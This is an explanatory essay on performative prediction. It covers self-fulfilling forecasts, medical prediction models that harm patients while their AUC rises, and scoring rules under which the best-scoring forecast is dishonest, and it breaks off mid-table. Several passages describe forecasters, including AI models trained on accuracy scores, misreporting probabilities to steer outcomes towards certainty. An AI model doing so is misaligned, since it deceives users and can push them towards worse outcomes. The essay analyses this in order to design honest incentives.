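If people react to a public forecast, can it still be correct? Two papers from 1954 proved that it can, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Write $R(p)$ for the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $p$, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The published forecast is correct if

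$$R(p) = p.$$

A forecast with this property is a *fixed point*, meaning that it is correct once someone has issued it. The proof assumes that $R$ is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome can't be below 0 or above 1, so $R(p)-p$ is at least zero when $p=0$ and at most zero when $p=1$. Because this difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

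Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point a published forecast is above 50%, she loses a quarter of a point, because some supporters decide that she doesn't need them. If a pollster publishes the private estimate of 60%, she will win 57.5%, but a published forecast of 58% will be exactly right because it lowers her vote by two points.

There may be several fixed points. On a difficult course where encouragement matters enough, either "10% of you will finish" or "90% of you will finish" might prove correct if the teacher announced it. The theorem guarantees that at least one correct public forecast exists, but that forecast may predict a bad outcome.

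The theorem doesn't apply when people act on thresholds. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, and that pupils of a certain kind graduate 80% of the time with help and 30% without it. No single forecast is correct for these pupils, because any forecast below 50% will be too low and any forecast of 50% or more will be too high.

### Stability, optimality and two ways to lower error

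Machine-learning researchers usually settle for a small average error instead of a perfect forecast. Let $\theta$ stand for a forecasting model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when people use it. Let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D})$ be the model's average error on cases drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the cases that result from its own use:

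$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no alternative has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no alternative has a lower error on the cases that the model itself led to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data these models generate never give a reason to replace them. Another model may still have a much smaller error if it is used instead. Stability is easy to check with data gathered while the model is in use, but such data generally don't show how another model would have performed in its place, since it would have led to different cases.

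Developers often deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results, which tends to lead to stability. If the election were repeated under the same conditions and the pollster always published the last result as the next forecast, the forecasts would run 60%, 57.5%, 58.1%, 58.0% and then stay there. They settle because the voters react weakly. If the candidate lost more than one point for each point of forecast, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general theorem that, for suitably well-behaved error functions, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

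A stable forecast need not be the one with the smallest error. Suppose that users in the ambitious job try harder when they hear a higher number, so that each extra point of forecast raises the chance of staying by half a point:

$$R(p) = 0.35 + 0.5p.$$

A forecast of 70% is stable, because 70% of the users who hear it stay. Its expected Brier score is 0.21. If the adviser says "100%" instead, 85% stay, and the expected score improves to 0.15. No other forecast scores better, so the performatively optimal forecast is 100%, which is 15 points above the share of users who stay.

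Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of lowering error by splitting the performative risk. If $\phi$ is the model now in use and $\theta$ is a possible replacement, then

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\phi))\big].$$

*Learning* lowers the first term, the new model's error on cases as they are now. *Steering* lowers the bracketed term, the change in that error once the new model has changed the cases. In the job example, switching from "70%" to "100%" looks like a mistake on current data because 30% of users are leaving, which makes the first term 0.30, worse than the present 0.21. But the new forecast persuades half of those users to stay, so the bracketed term is −0.15 and the total falls to 0.15, even though the adviser has learned nothing new about its users.

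The gain from steering depends on how much a forecaster can influence people. If each extra percentage point in the forecast raised the chance of staying by only a tenth of a point, and 70% were still the stable forecast, the adviser would score best by saying "72.5%", but this would improve its score by only 0.0005. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term *performative power* for the largest average change that a firm could make to its users' data with the actions open to it. For instance, a navigation service with millions of drivers can shape the traffic it predicts, but it would have less effect if some of those drivers moved to a competitor. A firm with no performative power can improve its accuracy only by learning to predict its users better.

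### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The 1954 results show that correct public forecasts exist, but not how to find one without knowing how people will react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if outcomes change abruptly in response to them. The main assumptions are that outcomes lie in a bounded range and that forecasts change what happens to people without changing who they are.

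Perdomo judges a forecaster by a collection of tests. Each test $c$ gives a weight to every combination of a person's characteristics $x$ and a forecast $p$. The forecaster passes if the weighted errors average out to almost nothing:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(x,p)\,(y-p)\,]\,\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. A test that weights everybody equally checks only that the forecasts are right on average, which is the standard Perdomo attributes to the 1954 work. A test that weights only people over fifty with forecasts near 70% checks that the forecasts are right on average for that group.

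To find forecasts that pass, Perdomo treats forecasting as a game. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning a person's characteristics into a forecast, and an opponent who knows the rule chooses the outcome. Several known algorithms keep the average error small however the opponent plays, so they also work when people react to the forecast. One of them, K29, uses its past errors for similar people and similar forecasts to search for a forecast at which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In some rounds it forecasts 0 or 1 instead.

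After $n$ rounds, the forecaster has $n$ rules and picks one at random for each new person. With these algorithms, the error on the tests shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. This is as fast as in ordinary problems where the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

Choosing forecasts at random avoids the difficulty with thresholds. In the school example, a forecaster could say "just under 50%" for a randomly chosen 40% of the pupils and "50%" for the rest. The graduation rate would then be $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.50$, which matches the average forecast. But pupils with the lower forecast would graduate 80% of the time and the others 30% of the time, so neither forecast would help the pupil who heard it.

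Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster who passes suitable tests is performatively stable but may still be far from optimal. In his example, the probability of an event depends only on the forecast $p$. The probability is $p + 0.01$ if $p$ is 0.5 or less, and $p - 0.01$ if $p$ is higher.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
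| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.214 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.214 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose a forecaster tosses a coin and says "50%" after heads and "50.1%" after tails, and the event then happens 51% of the time after heads and 49.1% of the time after tails. Every forecast is wrong by one percentage point, but the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50.05%. In any test that gives nearly equal weights to nearly equal forecasts, the errors almost cancel, and they cancel more completely the closer the two forecasts are. An auditor would notice the errors only by treating "50%" and "50.1%" as separate forecasts.

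By this standard, the forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated. But its squared error is about 0.25, the same as from forecasting 50% for every toss of a fair coin. The forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. A forecaster who always says 0% or always says 100% has an error of only 0.01.

That forecaster has no more foresight than the one who tosses a coin. The penalty for misreporting is 0.0001 for every forecast in the table, so the whole improvement from 0.25 to 0.01 comes from the uncertainty term, $q(1-q)$. Saying "0%" or "100%" makes the event almost certain to turn out as forecast.

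Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to both forecast accurately and steer the outcome. His example doesn't settle which way it should steer, because forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same error. Suppose the event is that the user loses their home. If the adviser says "0%", 1% of users lose their homes, and if it says "100%", 99% do. A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other. If training improved the score in small steps, an adviser that started by forecasting 40% would end at 0%, and one that started at 60% would end at 100%.

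Perdomo built the example to prove a point, and few real forecasts affect outcomes this much. But an adviser that can act after giving its forecast can have that much effect even if the forecast itself influences no one. If it could either rescue or ruin users, it could make either forecast come true.

### Valuing the outcome as well as accuracy

To prefer one of two equally accurate forecasts, a developer has to put a value on the outcomes. Kim and Perdomo describe how the *loss function*, the penalty that training tries to minimise, can do this. Squared error, $(p-y)^2$, measures only accuracy. The loss $1-y$ ignores the forecast and penalises every case in which $y=0$, so minimising it steers outcomes towards $y=1$. The loss $y$ steers them the other way. A developer can also combine accuracy with a preference about outcomes:

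$$(p-y)^2 + \lambda(1-y).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the outcome matters relative to accuracy. Suppose $y=1$ now means that the user keeps their home, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of 100% then has an expected loss of 0.011, compared with 0.109 for a forecast of 0%. The two forecasts tie when $\lambda$ is zero, and any $\lambda$ above zero would break the tie in the user's favour.

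The knowledge needed to steer people toward good outcomes can also be used to steer them toward bad ones. Kim and Perdomo give an example with two types of people and two possible decisions. In one version, things go well 80% of the time if the decision suits the person and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Anyone who knows which decision suits each person can choose decisions that give everybody an 80% chance of a good outcome, or only a 20% chance.

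A forecaster can also miss the pattern entirely. With randomly assigned decisions, things go well half the time for each type of person and half the time for each decision. A simple logistic regression, a standard statistical method, estimates the effects of the person and the decision separately, so it forecasts 50% in every case. This forecast is right on average but doesn't help anyone choose between decisions.

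Perdomo points out that matching forecasts to the outcomes that follow them leads to a stable model, while modelling what would follow each decision, as Kim and Perdomo do, can lead to an optimal one. The second approach requires data on several decisions, whereas a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing what any other forecast would have led to.

The developer also has to value the right outcome. If $y=1$ means that the user is still in the job, adding $\lambda(1-y)$ to the Brier score leaves the safe-choice and retention advisers tied for first place, because 95% of each adviser's users stay. A better loss function would count how much staying benefits each user, and those who stay only under pressure benefit little.

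Some people doubt that values belong in forecasting models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, summarises two positions that Khosrowi distinguishes. On the *appraisal view*, the influence of forecasts on outcomes can be good. On the *mitigation view*, modellers should predict how people will respond to a forecast and adjust the model to counteract the effect. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape models in ways that make the models less credible, and mitigation may give up benefits.

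Losing credibility is a serious concern for an adviser, because a forecast can fulfil itself only if people believe it. The adviser that says "100%" to encourage people keeps 85% of them in the job only while they believe that number. Once users learn that it says "100%" to encourage them, they have reason to ignore it, and the encouragement may stop working.

An adviser can often avoid this problem by keeping values out of its forecasts and using them only to choose what to recommend, as in Kim and Perdomo's method. It can honestly tell users their chances for both jobs and then recommend the better one for them. But this is not enough when hearing the number itself affects the user. If "10%" and "90%" would each be correct once the user had heard it, an honest adviser must still choose which to say, and accuracy alone gives it no reason to choose the one that is better for the user.

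## Accurate predictions that harm patients

Medical researchers have worked out in the most detail how an accurate forecast can do harm, because doctors often use forecasts to decide who receives treatment. These forecasts come from *outcome prediction models*, which estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as having a heart attack or surviving another year. A poor forecast can lead doctors either to give a treatment or to withhold it. They give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high risk of a heart attack, but when a treatment is scarce or hard on the patient, they may keep it for people with good forecasts, as with ventilators in a pandemic.

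Hospitals generally adopt a model because it predicted outcomes well in earlier studies. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can make patients worse off and look more accurate afterwards.

### Withholding treatment from the patients it helps

In their main example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise the centre to treat fewer people, and it decides to give radiotherapy only to those likely to live longest. Its researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them get worse forecasts and lose the treatment, even though these tumours respond best to radiotherapy.

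Suppose 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. Suppose also that 50% of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months if treated and 30% if not, while 80% of those with slow-growing tumours survive six months whether or not they are treated.

| | Survivors, fast-growing | Survivors, slow-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 130 of 200 | 0.66 |
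| After: only slow-growing treated | 30 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 110 of 200 | 0.75 |

The last column measures *discrimination*, or how well the model separates patients who survive from those who die. The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

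When a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC has a simple form, which van Amsterdam and colleagues derive in the appendix to their 2023 preprint. It is the average of two shares: the survivors who had the good forecast, and the patients who died who had the bad one. In the example,

$$\text{before: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{80}{130}+\tfrac{50}{70}\right)\approx 0.66, \qquad \text{after: } \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{80}{110}+\tfrac{70}{90}\right)\approx 0.75.$$

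The AUC went up because 20 more patients with bad forecasts died.

Other common measures barely reveal the harm. A forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies, so the model's average Brier score stays at 0.205. Calibration does get worse, because the model still forecasts 50% for patients who now survive only 30% of the time. If the centre retrains the model on the new records, the forecast for these patients drops to 30%. The model is then calibrated again, its Brier score improves to 0.185 and its AUC is still 0.75, but patients with fast-growing tumours still go without radiotherapy. The retrained model is also performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the outcomes that follow its use would not change it.

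The centre could have given radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, halving the number of treatments without losing anyone. To see this, it needed to know what radiotherapy does for each group, which a forecast of survival when everyone gets radiotherapy doesn't show.

### When a higher AUC means harm

The general result concerns a treatment that patients either receive or don't, an outcome $Y$ that either happens or doesn't, and a feature $x$ that divides patients into two groups. The model $f$ gives each group a forecast, and doctors treat a group if its forecast is above a threshold $\lambda$:

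$$\pi_f(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(x)>\lambda\\ 0 & \text{if } f(x)\le\lambda.\end{cases}$$

Here 1 means "treat" and 0 means "don't treat". The old policy, $\pi_0$, treated either everyone or no one, regardless of the feature. The new policy treats only one of the two groups.

A model is *harmful* to a group, in this account, if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. It is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it:

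$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi_f)\ge \mathrm{AUC}(\pi_0).$$

This definition is unusual. According to Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, people typically object to such a prophecy when the prediction makes the outcome match it. In the radiotherapy example, survival moved away from the forecast 50%, and only the ranking of the two groups grew stronger. The AUC definition also includes models that change nothing and models that strengthen the ranking by helping people.

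The main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. Because the old policy treated everybody alike and the new one doesn't, treatment changes for exactly one group. The AUC rises if this change moves the groups' outcomes further apart in the direction the model predicted, and falls if it moves them closer together. Suppose the treatment helps both groups and doctors now give it only to patients with good forecasts. If everyone received it before, the group with the worse forecast loses it and does worse. If no one did, the group with the better forecast gains it and does better. The AUC rises in both cases, but only the first change harms patients.

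To interpret a change in AUC, we therefore need to know whom doctors treat now and whom they treated before:

| Doctors now treat | Before, they treated | A rise in AUC means | A fall in AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

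A model that passed every earlier test, including tests on patients from other hospitals, can fall into any category in this table, because the table does not classify models by their accuracy on past data.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of treatment effects to see whether harmful cases require extreme conditions. They kept the combinations in which the treatment helped on average, as regulators usually require. Models that were both harmful and self-fulfilling appeared in the first and last rows of the table. These cases didn't require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups, and in some of them the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations used no patient data, so we can't infer from them how often hospitals use such models.

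Some real practices resemble the example. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with poor forecasts, assuming that more treatment would be futile. An accurate model will also predict worse outcomes for a group of patients that has long received worse treatment, and doctors may then withhold treatment that would have worked. Peter Bannister of the Institution of Engineering and Technology warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* that AI could further marginalise groups who already have poor access to treatment.

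The table depends on strong assumptions. Doctors must follow the threshold exactly, the mix of patients must stay the same, and the old policy must have treated everyone or no one. If doctors had been treating half of each group, the new policy would take treatment away from some patients and give it to others, and the AUC could rise whether patients gained or lost overall. The theorem also doesn't cover models with many features, repeated retraining, or harm to groups that the model doesn't distinguish. A simple case is enough to prove that a high AUC doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't make the table a reliable test for real hospitals. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model used without proper evaluation may have done harm.

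### Forecasts that stay calibrated

A second theorem concerns calibration. Suppose a model was calibrated on past patients, and the same model is still calibrated after doctors start using it to decide whom to treat. Write $\mu_0(x)$ for the chance of the outcome in group $x$ under the old policy and $\mu_f(x)$ for the chance under the new one. Calibration before and after means that the forecast equals both, so the two must be equal. Their difference is

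$$\mu_f(x)-\mu_0(x)=\big(\pi_f(x)-\pi_0(x)\big)\big(P(Y(1)=1\mid x)-P(Y(0)=1\mid x)\big),$$

where $Y(1)$ is the outcome with treatment and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. For this product to be zero, one of its factors must be zero. Either the group's treatment didn't change, or the treatment makes no difference to that group's chances. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model which stays calibrated is useless for deciding on treatment.

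That is true for the outcome the model predicts, but other outcomes may matter too. If the cancer centre stopped treating patients with slow-growing tumours and treated everyone else as before, 80% of the untreated patients would still survive and the forecasts would stay calibrated. A hundred patients would also avoid the side effects of radiotherapy, which was the purpose of the new policy.

The direction of a model's calibration error may show whether the model helped or harmed patients, though a loss of calibration alone doesn't. If fewer patients survive than the model predicted, outcomes have worsened since its data were collected. But this compares outcomes before and after the model was introduced, and other policies or general trends may also have changed in the meantime.

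Retraining can hide the error. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015–20 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so this patient doesn't receive it and dies. After withholding ECMO from similar patients for five years, the hospital retrains the model, and the forecast falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has improved since, the hospital has no results to show that it might now save these patients.

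*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Hospitals would need to record whether doctors had seen a forecast and whether they treated the patient anyway. Giving these outcomes less weight leaves less data to learn from, and if every hospital follows the same rule, that rule may soon have influenced every recent outcome.

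### Warnings that look worse because they work

A useful model can also lose accuracy because doctors act on it. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure stays up and the warning looks like a false alarm.

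Suppose the model flags 100 patients out of 200. Without extra treatment, 60% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others would develop low blood pressure, which gives an AUC of 0.77. Treating the flagged patients lowers their rate to 20%, so 40 of them avoid the condition, but the AUC falls to 0.60. If treatment lowered their rate to 5%, the AUC would be 0.41, which is worse than guessing. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off and lose the benefit.

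As with the epidemic projections of 2020, the same explanation could excuse a model that exaggerated the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. Falling accuracy may be a sign of success if clinicians nearly always act on the model's warnings, but if they mostly ignore them, the model's effect on treatment can't explain the fall. To measure this, hospitals would need records of which patients received treatment after a warning.

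A more direct test is to see what happens to similar patients without the treatment. Many hospitals use a fixed rule, such as offering help to every patient above a certain risk score. This leaves no untreated patients with high scores, so statisticians can't correct for the treatment by giving such patients more weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, used a trial at Michigan Medicine that randomly chose which of 1,518 patients would receive a check-in call after leaving hospital. The hospital wanted to know whether a new model from the company Epic predicted unplanned readmissions better than its existing score, LACE.

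The usual method uses only patients who received no call, which excluded 58% of the patients in this trial. Chen and colleagues found a way to include the patients who were called. They estimated each patient's chance of readmission without a call and, separately, the effect of the call. They used each estimate to reweight the called patients to resemble those who weren't called, then averaged the two results. The usual method needed more than 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting Epic's advantage, while the new one needed about 200.

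This method requires randomised data and good estimates of both quantities. It also measures only how well a model predicts readmission when nobody calls the patient. A hospital could find that one model is better at this and still not know whether using it to choose whom to call would prevent more readmissions.

### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

To help with a treatment decision, a model has to estimate what would happen under each option. Researchers call this *prediction under intervention*. In the cancer example, for fast-growing tumours, such a model would forecast 50% survival with radiotherapy and 30% without it. For slow-growing tumours it would forecast 80% either way, so doctors could see that radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing ones.

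Most models instead predict risk under the care that patients received in the past. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of death from pneumonia that was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home. It predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because they had often received effective intensive care in hospital. Sending them home based on that prediction could have been dangerous. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, has a related problem. Some people in its data started taking statins during follow-up, so a low predicted risk doesn't guarantee a low risk without statins.

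Adding treatment to the model as one more predictor doesn't solve this. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes into a cardiovascular model built on data from more than 400,000 New Zealanders. The model predicted a five-year risk of 11% if she was taking blood-pressure medication and 8% if she wasn't. The medication probably isn't the cause of the higher risk. People take it because they have had high blood pressure, and the model didn't include their earlier episodes.

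A model built only from treated patients contains no information about what happens without treatment. A review of 58 studies that modelled outcomes of ECMO found that all used only patients who had received it, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Randomised trials provide the cleanest data for prediction under intervention, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Researchers who use ordinary medical records instead need to know when each patient started and stopped treatment, and need data on everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, including factors that changed over time.

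Getting treatment effects right can also make a model worse at predicting outcomes. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that these models often fix a drug's effect at a value taken from causal evidence. For blood-pressure drugs, the value that predicts best commonly has the opposite sign, as in the New Zealand model. The paper proposes using two components. One predicts the patient's risk if current treatments continue, and can use whatever predicts best. The other estimates how that risk would change if treatment changed, which still requires sound causal evidence.

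### Monitoring models and testing their effects

A model's inputs are the easiest thing for hospitals to monitor, because they don't have to wait for outcomes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, monitored the inputs to a model that chose which chronically ill patients nurses should follow up first. In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test, which followed a change of test kit that March. This monitoring can catch faulty inputs, but it would miss the harm at the cancer centre, where the tumours were the same before and after.

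Monitoring accuracy requires outcome data, which are often scarce. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), clinicians often check performance by hand, at irregular intervals and as an average over all patients, so a decline may do serious harm before anyone notices. More rigorous checks on particular groups would help detect declines caused by changes in equipment or in the patient population. But more frequent checks of the AUC wouldn't have helped the cancer centre, because the AUC was rising. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI also concentrate on predictive performance. To detect harm, hospitals would have to track who receives treatment and how patients fare, for groups chosen in advance.

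Hospitals may also use a second AI system to judge the first one's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, to reveal changes in the judge. Clinicians should also review fresh cases, because a judge that does well on old cases may do badly on new kinds of patients. If the judge decides which outputs reach doctors, this review should include outputs it rejected.

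This monitoring doesn't replace a comparison with patients whose doctors didn't use the model. In a *cluster-randomised trial*, researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get access to the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. With the invented numbers for the cancer centre, such a trial would find 65% survival without the model and 55% with it. Researchers wouldn't need to work out why each patient received treatment, but they would need outcomes from enough separate hospitals or teams. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model or the care around it may have changed.

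*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) reports that only a small fraction of publications on clinical risk models evaluate the models' effect on patients. For models that hospitals keep updating, it proposes a cheaper evaluation that compares patients just above and just below the treatment threshold, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues do for forecasts that come in steps. Researchers need each patient's score, the threshold in force at the time, a clearly defined treatment and the outcome. The comparison estimates the treatment's effect on patients near the threshold, but the effect may differ for patients far from it.

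## Rewarding advisers whose advice decides what happens

Trials can show afterwards whether a forecaster's advice helped people, but they don't give the forecaster a reason to be honest. That is the purpose of scoring rules, and the usual ones stop working when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an adviser tells a student the chance $p$ of passing an exam, and a discouraging number makes the student study less. The true chance of passing is then

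$$q = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

The only honest forecast is 40%, because $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. But it doesn't get the best score:

| Forecast | True chance of passing | Penalty for misreporting | Uncertainty, $q(1-q)$ | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The expected score is $0.2 + 0.1p$, so the adviser does best by saying "0%". That forecast is 20 points too low, which worsens the score by 0.04, but it also makes failure more certain, which improves the score by 0.08. The student's chance of passing halves. In the earlier job example, influence of the same strength led the adviser to say "100%", because the honest forecast there was above 50%. In both cases the score rewards the adviser for pushing the event's probability towards 0% or 100%, whichever is already nearer.

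### How far the best-scoring forecast lies from the truth

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem, because under any strictly proper rule there are situations where a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one. They also prove that if the way outcomes respond to forecasts varies smoothly and at random, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never has the best score.

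The Brier score shows why. In the student's case, forecasting 39% instead of the honest 40% lowers the chance of passing to 39.5%. The forecast is then half a point too low, which adds a penalty of only 0.000025, because the error is squared. But the lower chance of passing improves the score by reducing the uncertainty term by about 0.001, roughly forty times as much. This gain is roughly proportional to the misreport, so it outweighs the squared penalty when the misreport is small.

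We can also work out how large the lie will be. Let each extra point of forecast raise the true chance by $\alpha$ points. Setting the derivative of the expected Brier score to zero gives

$$p - q = \alpha\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $\alpha$ is below one half, the best forecast is therefore too extreme by $\alpha$ times its distance from 50%. With stronger influence, it is 0% or 100%. If the honest forecast is 40% and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the adviser says 38.75% and the true chance is 39.9%, a difference that would hardly matter to most users. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the adviser says 32.5% and the true chance is 37.75%.

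Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same quantity is an upper limit even when the response isn't a straight line, provided $\alpha$ is the strongest response anywhere. With two outcomes, the error is at most $\alpha/2$. A developer who knows an adviser has little influence can therefore keep using the Brier score and accept a small error.

With two outcomes, a developer can also make the error as small as they like by changing the proper scoring rule. However, any rule that does this must reward honesty far more at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near 67% and a few cents when it is near 50%. An AI model trained on such a rule might forecast badly wherever the reward for accuracy was small.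 With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum, which grows in proportion to the influence when the influence is weak. Most questions about a career have more than two possible outcomes, since a person may be promoted, stay put, move or be dismissed.

To estimate typical errors, the researchers simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 randomly generated response rules. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the honest forecast. For comparison, moving ten percentage points from one outcome to another changes a forecast by a distance of 0.14. Because the response rules were arbitrary, these averages are weak evidence of how far a real adviser would stray.

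Even a rule that guaranteed honesty wouldn't settle which of several honest forecasts the adviser should give. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove correct if published, because of how readers would react. The expected Brier score is the same for 10% and 90%.

Developers mostly train forecasting models on past events, where steering is impossible. Hudson lists several ways steering could still appear. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers might keep whichever versions of a model do best in live use, or competition between companies might have the same effect. Or, while training on historical data, a model might learn to pursue good scores and continue to do so once its forecasts have consequences.

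One response is to fit each new forecast only to the latest results, as the pollster did in the repeated election. This removes the reward for steering towards predictable outcomes. But it doesn't help us choose between the bank forecasts, because the starting point determines which honest forecast the process settles on.

### Forecasts for every action

A forecast usually affects outcomes through what people do in response, so another approach is to ask for a separate forecast under each possible action. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, which run one betting market for each action and cancel the bets on actions that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how an expert can profit from lying in such a market.

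In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of a profit in the final forecasts. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade believes solar's chance is one third and agrees with the market about wind. The market pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, the solar bets are void, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert correctly lowers solar to one third but falsely says that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the market pays the expert for the correction. The company ends up with a one-third chance of a profit instead of 40%.

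Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this problem in 2010 and proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no *symmetric* scoring rule can guarantee an honest forecast for that action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which are good. The proof assumes a single expert and a decision maker who never acts at random, and later work has explored relaxing both conditions.

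In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash let the decision maker act partly at random and ask when a scoring rule is proper *for a decision rule*. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) defines this to mean that an expert who knows how the decision maker will use the report can maximize their expected score by reporting the true outcome probabilities for every action. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that honesty is strictly the best policy only if the decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen.

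Acting at random isn't enough, because the adviser can still make the predictable action more likely. The decision maker must also divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Let $\varphi(a)$ be the chance that the user takes action $a$, and let $p_a$ be the forecast for that action. If chance alone selects the action, the adviser's expected score is

$$\sum_a \varphi(a)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(p_a - Y(a))^2\big]}{\varphi(a)} \;=\; \sum_a \mathbb{E}\big[(p_a - Y(a))^2\big].$$

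The probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the Brier scores that the adviser would get if somebody could test every forecast. The adviser may still influence which action the user takes, but this no longer affects the total, so each forecast scores best when it is true.

In the job example, suppose each user has a 90% chance of taking the job that looks better and a 10% chance of taking the other. An honest adviser says that 70% of people stay in the ambitious job and 95% in the safe one. A dishonest adviser says that only 20% stay in the ambitious job, which makes the safe one look better.

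| Forecasts (ambitious, safe) | Job taken 90% of the time | Expected Brier score, undivided | Expected score after dividing |
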